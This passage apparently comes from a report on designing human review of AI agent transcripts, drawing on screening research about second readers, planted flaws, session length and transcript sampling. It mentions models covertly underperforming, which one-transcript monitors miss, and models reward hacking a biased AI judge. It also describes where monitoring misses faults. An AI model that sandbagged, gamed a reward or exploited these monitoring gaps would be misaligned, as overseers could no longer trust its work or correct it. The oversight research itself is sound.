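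People who know a model well may also notice more easily when it does poor work. Shenoy and colleagues write that OpenAI reported signs of covert underperformance in some models, meaning that they did worse than they could without saying so. In a single transcript, such work can look like an ordinary failure. Staff who use a model every day know roughly what it can normally do, but a monitor that reads one transcript at a time can't compare the work with the model's usual performance.

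## Ways of organizing review that catch more

An organization can also catch more faults without an AI critic by changing how many people read each transcript, what else they read that day and which transcripts they open. Researchers have measured most of these changes on mammograms, baggage x-rays and screens full of letters, where the target is in one place and each item takes seconds or minutes to read. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to transcripts than its size.

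### Independent readers

A second reader helps if the two people miss different things. If each catches 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so together they catch 51%. A third reader raises this to about 66%. These figures count a fault as caught if any reader flags it. If two of the three must agree, the team catches only 22%, less than one reader working alone.

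False alarms also add up, so if each reader wrongly flags 2% of sound transcripts, two readers together wrongly flag about 4% and three about 6%. Adding a second reader is still better than asking one reader to flag more readily, which would leave d' unchanged. By the formulas given earlier, d' rises from 1.5 for one such reader to 1.8 for two together and 2.0 for three.

In practice, misses on repeated looks are partly related. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) had 21 people look for a T among similar-looking Ls and showed them every display twice (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*). With 18 letters on the screen, people missed 41% of the targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the misses had been unrelated, people would have missed 15% both times. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the misses were random, so another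 look had a fair chance of finding the target. They also describe an earlier experiment in which most of the repeated misses were of faint targets. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* also attributes repeated misses to the target.

Faults in code vary in difficulty much more than letters do. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues with the vacation program, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection and 21% found the unchecked amount, an average of 43%. If one reviewer's misses were unrelated to another's, two reviewers would together catch 68% of the faults. But two reviewers picked at random from that experiment would find the SQL injection 88% of the time and the unchecked amount 38% of the time, an average of 63%. Three reviewers would find the unchecked amount only about half the time.

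The largest body of evidence on second readers comes from breast screening. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analyzed the mammograms of 805,206 women in England, each read by two people. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers (8.9%), and these tended to be smaller and less aggressive. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women for further tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Because the clinics settled disagreements by arbitration, they recalled only 4.08%. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader would have.

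When faults are rare, a second reading takes many hours for each extra fault it finds. In breast cancer screening, second readers found one extra cancer in about every 1,284 readings. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, report an average reading time of 69 seconds, or about 25 hours per extra cancer. At 35 minutes per transcript, the same number of second readings would take about 750 hours.

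Other screening data show smaller gains, or gains that came with more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader added 82 cancers to the 616 found by the first, but false alarms rose from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 mammograms. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* studied the 28 possible pairs of eight radiologists. The average share of cancers caught rose from 63.9% for one reader to 68.6% for a pair. It would have risen to 87% if the two readers' misses had been unrelated. Some of the cancers may not have been visible at all. Two breast specialists accounted for 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found, so it probably helps if the second reader knows things the first does not.

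Second readers should also not see the first reader's verdict. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests after her first screening, second readers agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. The clinics chose which system to use, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

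Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether double reading reduces misses of rare targets. In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that it does. In an older experiment by Wolfe's group, two searchers together missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone.

In the closest evidence from AI review, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" ChatGPT answers, though some of those answers may not have been faulty. A company with a backlog should also consider having the second reader review different transcripts instead. Suppose that one transcript in ten is faulty and each reader catches 30% of faults. Two people catch about 5 faults if they read the same 100 transcripts, and 6 if they each read a different 100.

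### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent readers also make it possible to estimate how many faults neither of them found. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count wild animals:

estimated total = faults found by A × faults found by B ÷ faults found by both

Suppose Ana finds 20 faults in a set of transcripts and Ben finds 15, including 10 that Ana also found. Ben caught half of the faults Ana found. If he caught half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so an estimated five remain.

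The estimate tends to be too low because Ana's list contains more of the easy faults, which Ben is also likely to find. Suppose there are 60 faults, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each reader has an 80% chance of catching each obvious one and a 10% chance of catching each obscure one. Each reader then finds about 20 faults, with about 13 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 30, half the true number.

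The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues can be used to test the formula because the total number of targets was known. Out of every 100 targets, people found 59 the first time, 64 the second time and 43 both times. The formula gives an estimated total of 88, which implies that people missed 8 targets both times, but they missed 20.

In breast screening, the gap looks much larger. Among women whose second reader could not see the first reader's verdict, Cooper and colleagues counted 3,066 cancers found by first readers, 3,226 by second readers and 3,355 in all. If each of the 3,355 was flagged by at least one reader, both readers found 2,937 of them, and the formula suggests that both missed only 13. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed up women from the same trial and found that for every 100 cancers detected at screening, another 23 were found through symptoms within three years. At that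 rate, the group with 3,355 detected cancers would have had about 780 more. Many of these may have been invisible or absent at screening, but 13 is still not a credible estimate of how many cancers both readers missed.

The estimate can also be too high. Two reviewers rarely make the same mistaken report, so such reports inflate the total unless somebody first confirms each fault. The estimate also rises if Ana concentrates on the start of each transcript and Ben on the end, because their lists will barely overlap even if together they miss little. When the counts are small, a slight change in the overlap matters too. With 8 faults in common instead of 10, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. If both people have read everything and somebody has confirmed the faults, it is best to treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

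### Planted flaws with feedback

Planting flaws counters the low-prevalence effect by making flaws less rare. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a fake weapon or explosive to the x-ray of a real traveler's bag. When a screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was fake. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), authorities have mainly used the system to train screeners and monitor their performance, but the planted threats may also help screeners find real ones.

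An experiment with airport officers suggests that seeing frequent threats can improve detection even after threats become rare again. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how officers searched five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

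*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the laboratory method behind such experiments. Wolfe's group gave people 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. People got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their d' stayed about the same. In later studies with airport screeners and specialists who look for cervical cancer, bursts also improved d'.

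Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the work instead. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students did not inspect more letters, but looked sooner at letters resembling the most frequently planted target.

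That focus limits what planting can do. In another of these experiments, people who saw planted targets of only one kind became no better at finding the other kind. In an experiment by Wolfe's group, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images likewise did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. A company that plants only leaked passwords should therefore not expect its reviewers to catch slanted summaries more often.

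Chen and Howe compared planting extra targets with double reading at the same workload, and planting did no better. In the double-reading condition, 4% of images contained a target, two people searched each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the planting condition, one person searched each image and spent the time saved searching for planted targets, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. Other people then checked what that person had flagged. With simulated tumors, planting probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. With letters as targets, the result was unclear. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, but Chen and Howe considered the results poor enough to recommend against a clinical trial.

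Feedback on every item can backfire. When faults are rare, it makes people need more evidence before they flag one, and Caruso and colleagues estimate that it adds nearly one standard deviation to this shift. Giving feedback only on planted flaws avoids the problem. That feedback may be unnecessary too, since the last experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that planting works by making targets seem more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people also miss less when told they had missed targets that were never there, but an employer would have to deceive its reviewers to do this.

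Planted flaws also take up reading time. In the experiments with two targets, a quarter of the displays were planted. If a reviewer has time for 43 transcripts a week and a quarter are planted, only 32 are real. If each real transcript contains one fault, then at the hit rates above the reviewer would catch 24 faults a week with planting and 29 without it. At those rates, planting increases the total catch only if it takes up less than about 10% of the reading.

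A smaller number of planted flaws still gives a useful but rough measure of how much reviewers miss. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted flaws has a measured hit rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

Researchers can plant faults in the training of AI models too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and used its scores to train a model. By tracking the scores with and without the bias, they could tell roughly when the model began to exploit it. They used this to test an AI agent that looks for such exploitation in training logs. Researchers could use the same logs to test human reviewers.

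### Training reviewers

Reviewers can learn either what faults look like or what normal material looks like. The code experiments suggest that knowing about a particular flaw helps people find it, but that general experience and security courses don't reliably help. Teaching reviewers known flaws also leaves out any that nobody has thought of yet.

*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments on training people to recognize permitted items. Novices learned 14 categories of these items, so that anything else in a bag would stand out. They could then search simulated baggage effectively without having learned what the threats looked like.

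For the bookkeeper's agent, this training would cover the ordinary steps of merging two records, such as comparing names, moving invoices and deleting the duplicate. A new account number would then stand out because it isn't part of a merge. It is unclear how well this would work for agents that handle many different tasks, because their normal behavior varies far more than the contents of a suitcase.

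### Shorter sessions

Time limits on review sessions have less support than classic vigilance research would suggest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers the experts caught did not change significantly as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Between the first woman and the 200th, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

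Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became stricter about whom to recall. They missed few additional cancers as a result, because they had been recalling women with only slight signs. A Norwegian study found that over the first 100 cases, cancers detected fell by about 5% and false alarms fell by 19%. Transcript reviewers who are already reluctant to flag could lose more correct flags if they became stricter.

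The English experts chose when to stop, so the data do not show what happens when people have to continue while tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose the length of their sessions. They also describe an airport study in which one group of screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time and another worked for up to 60, taking breaks when they wanted. Both groups detected the same share of planted threats.

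Approving an agent's commands may be different. In Anthropic's test, people blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Limiting the number of requests is therefore worth testing, though nobody has shown that a break would restore the higher rate.

### Splitting a long transcript

Splitting a transcript among several people gives each of them less to read, but they can miss faults that depend on two distant passages. If three people each read a third of the transcript and each passage is equally likely to be anywhere, the same person sees both only about one time in three. Everyone should at least read the original request, since otherwise the person with step 19 of the bookkeeper's transcript would not know the rule about phone calls.

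Two people can instead each read everything, but in different orders. In the code review study by Fregnan and colleagues, 61% of participants found a bug when it was in the first file and 36% found it when it was in the last. If two reviewers both start with the first file and their misses are unrelated, at least one would find this bug 85% of the time in the first file and 59% in the last. If they start at opposite ends, at least one would find it about 75% of the time in either place. The average detection rate barely changes, but bugs in the last file are no longer easier to miss.

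In an English breast screening trial, having second readers go through batches of mammograms in the opposite order from first readers had no effect on cancer detection. *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary by the British research funder NIHR, explains that accuracy did not fall over a batch, so a new order had no decline to correct. A long transcript may be different because it is a single document, and reviewers may stop before the end.

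### Matched pairs for bias

Reviewers need matched pairs, such as Daniel's and Laura's reference letters, to detect comparative bias, because a second reader of the same letter would still have nothing to compare it with. Someone should remove names and pronouns before the reviewer decides which letter is stronger, so that expectations don't influence the judgment.

The number of pairs matters more than how carefully reviewers read them. In the earlier example, 100 pairs were enough to tell the biased model from a fair one, but reviewers would have to read 200 letters for each characteristic. With only 25 pairs, the biased model would favor the man in about nine and the woman in about four, and a fair model would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

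### Choosing what to read

When reviewers can read only a few transcripts, which ones they read may affect the result more than how they read them. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, and its team can read 214. A simple rule picks out the 1,000 transcripts in which an agent handled money, passwords or outside systems, and 60 of these are harmful. Reviewers catch half of the harmful transcripts they read.

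If the team reads 214 transcripts at random, it opens about two harmful ones and catches one. If it takes all 214 from the risky group, it opens about 13 and catches six. The reviewers also see a harmful transcript once in every 17 instead of once in 100, which should make them less reluctant to flag.

The other 40 harmful transcripts would then go unread every time. Anthropic's July search missed both the January incident and the false murder tip because neither was among the transcripts it covered. Reading some transcripts at random gives every kind of harm a chance of being noticed, including kinds that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee.

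A random sample also limits how common harm can be among the transcripts that nobody read. If reviewers find nothing in n randomly chosen transcripts, then with 95% confidence

share of harmful transcripts < 3 ÷ (n × hit rate)

If reviewers catch half of the harmful transcripts they read and find none in a sample of 50, the team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 12% of transcripts are harmful. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 600 transcripts with no harm found. Assuming the highest possible hit rate would make the limit too low, so the company needs to estimate the rate by planting flaws in transcripts and measuring the share that reviewers catch.

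In the same example, if misses are unrelated, 100 second readings of risky transcripts catch 1.5 harmful ones that the first reader missed, while 100 first readings of the other transcripts catch about 0.2. The company would therefore do better to read risky transcripts twice than to spend all of that time on the others, while still reading some transcripts at random to check whether the rule still works.

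### Designs that failed

Showing people where they have looked has not reduced search errors. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments in which such feedback had essentially no benefit. In one of them, people did better when they gave a first answer and were then shown the areas they had skipped, but the improvement disappeared in a nearly identical repeat. A review tool that highlights unread passages may therefore help less than its designers expect.

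Becker and colleagues list other attempts to help people find rare targets. Recording searchers on video made them better overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Showing half of the items at a time did not remove this effect either. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present, did remove it. But this method produces a suspect in every display, and the effect returned when researchers added a second question about whether the suspect was a target.

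### The designs compared

For comparison, the table includes the instruction, described earlier, to look for security flaws. An asterisk marks designs whose effects have been measured only outside AI review.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader* | Chance oversights | Only the second reader found 8.9% of cancers; with arbitration, recalls fell from 4.76% to 4.08% | Strong for mammograms |
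| Hiding the first verdict* | Deference to the first reader | Agreement with a recall fell from 74.7% to 69.8% | Moderate; large but not randomized |
| Capture-recapture estimate* | Unknown number of misses | Estimated 88 targets when there were 100 | Good evidence that it runs low |
| Planted flaws* | Rarity of faults | Hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%; in another experiment, false alarms almost tripled | Mixed; mostly laboratory studies |
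| Training on normal items* | Unfamiliar faults | Novices searched baggage effectively without learning the threats | Limited; simulated baggage |
| Instruction to look for security flaws* | Attention to other things | Share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54% | Good for code review; one experiment |
| Shorter sessions* | Fading attention | No benefit at airports; no loss of cancers in long, self-paced sessions | Fairly strong evidence against fixed limits for mammograms |
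| Opposite reading orders* | Neglect of late material | No effect on cancer detection | Strong for mammograms; untested for long documents |
| Splitting a transcript | Too much to read | Not measured | Reasoning only |
| Matched pairs | Bias invisible in one output | Revealed bias in many models | Strong for testing models; gain for human reviewers not measured |
| Risk-based and random selection | Unread transcripts | About six harmful transcripts caught instead of one, in an invented example | Arithmetic only |
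| Showing people where they looked* | Skipped areas | Essentially none in six experiments | Fairly strong evidence of failure |
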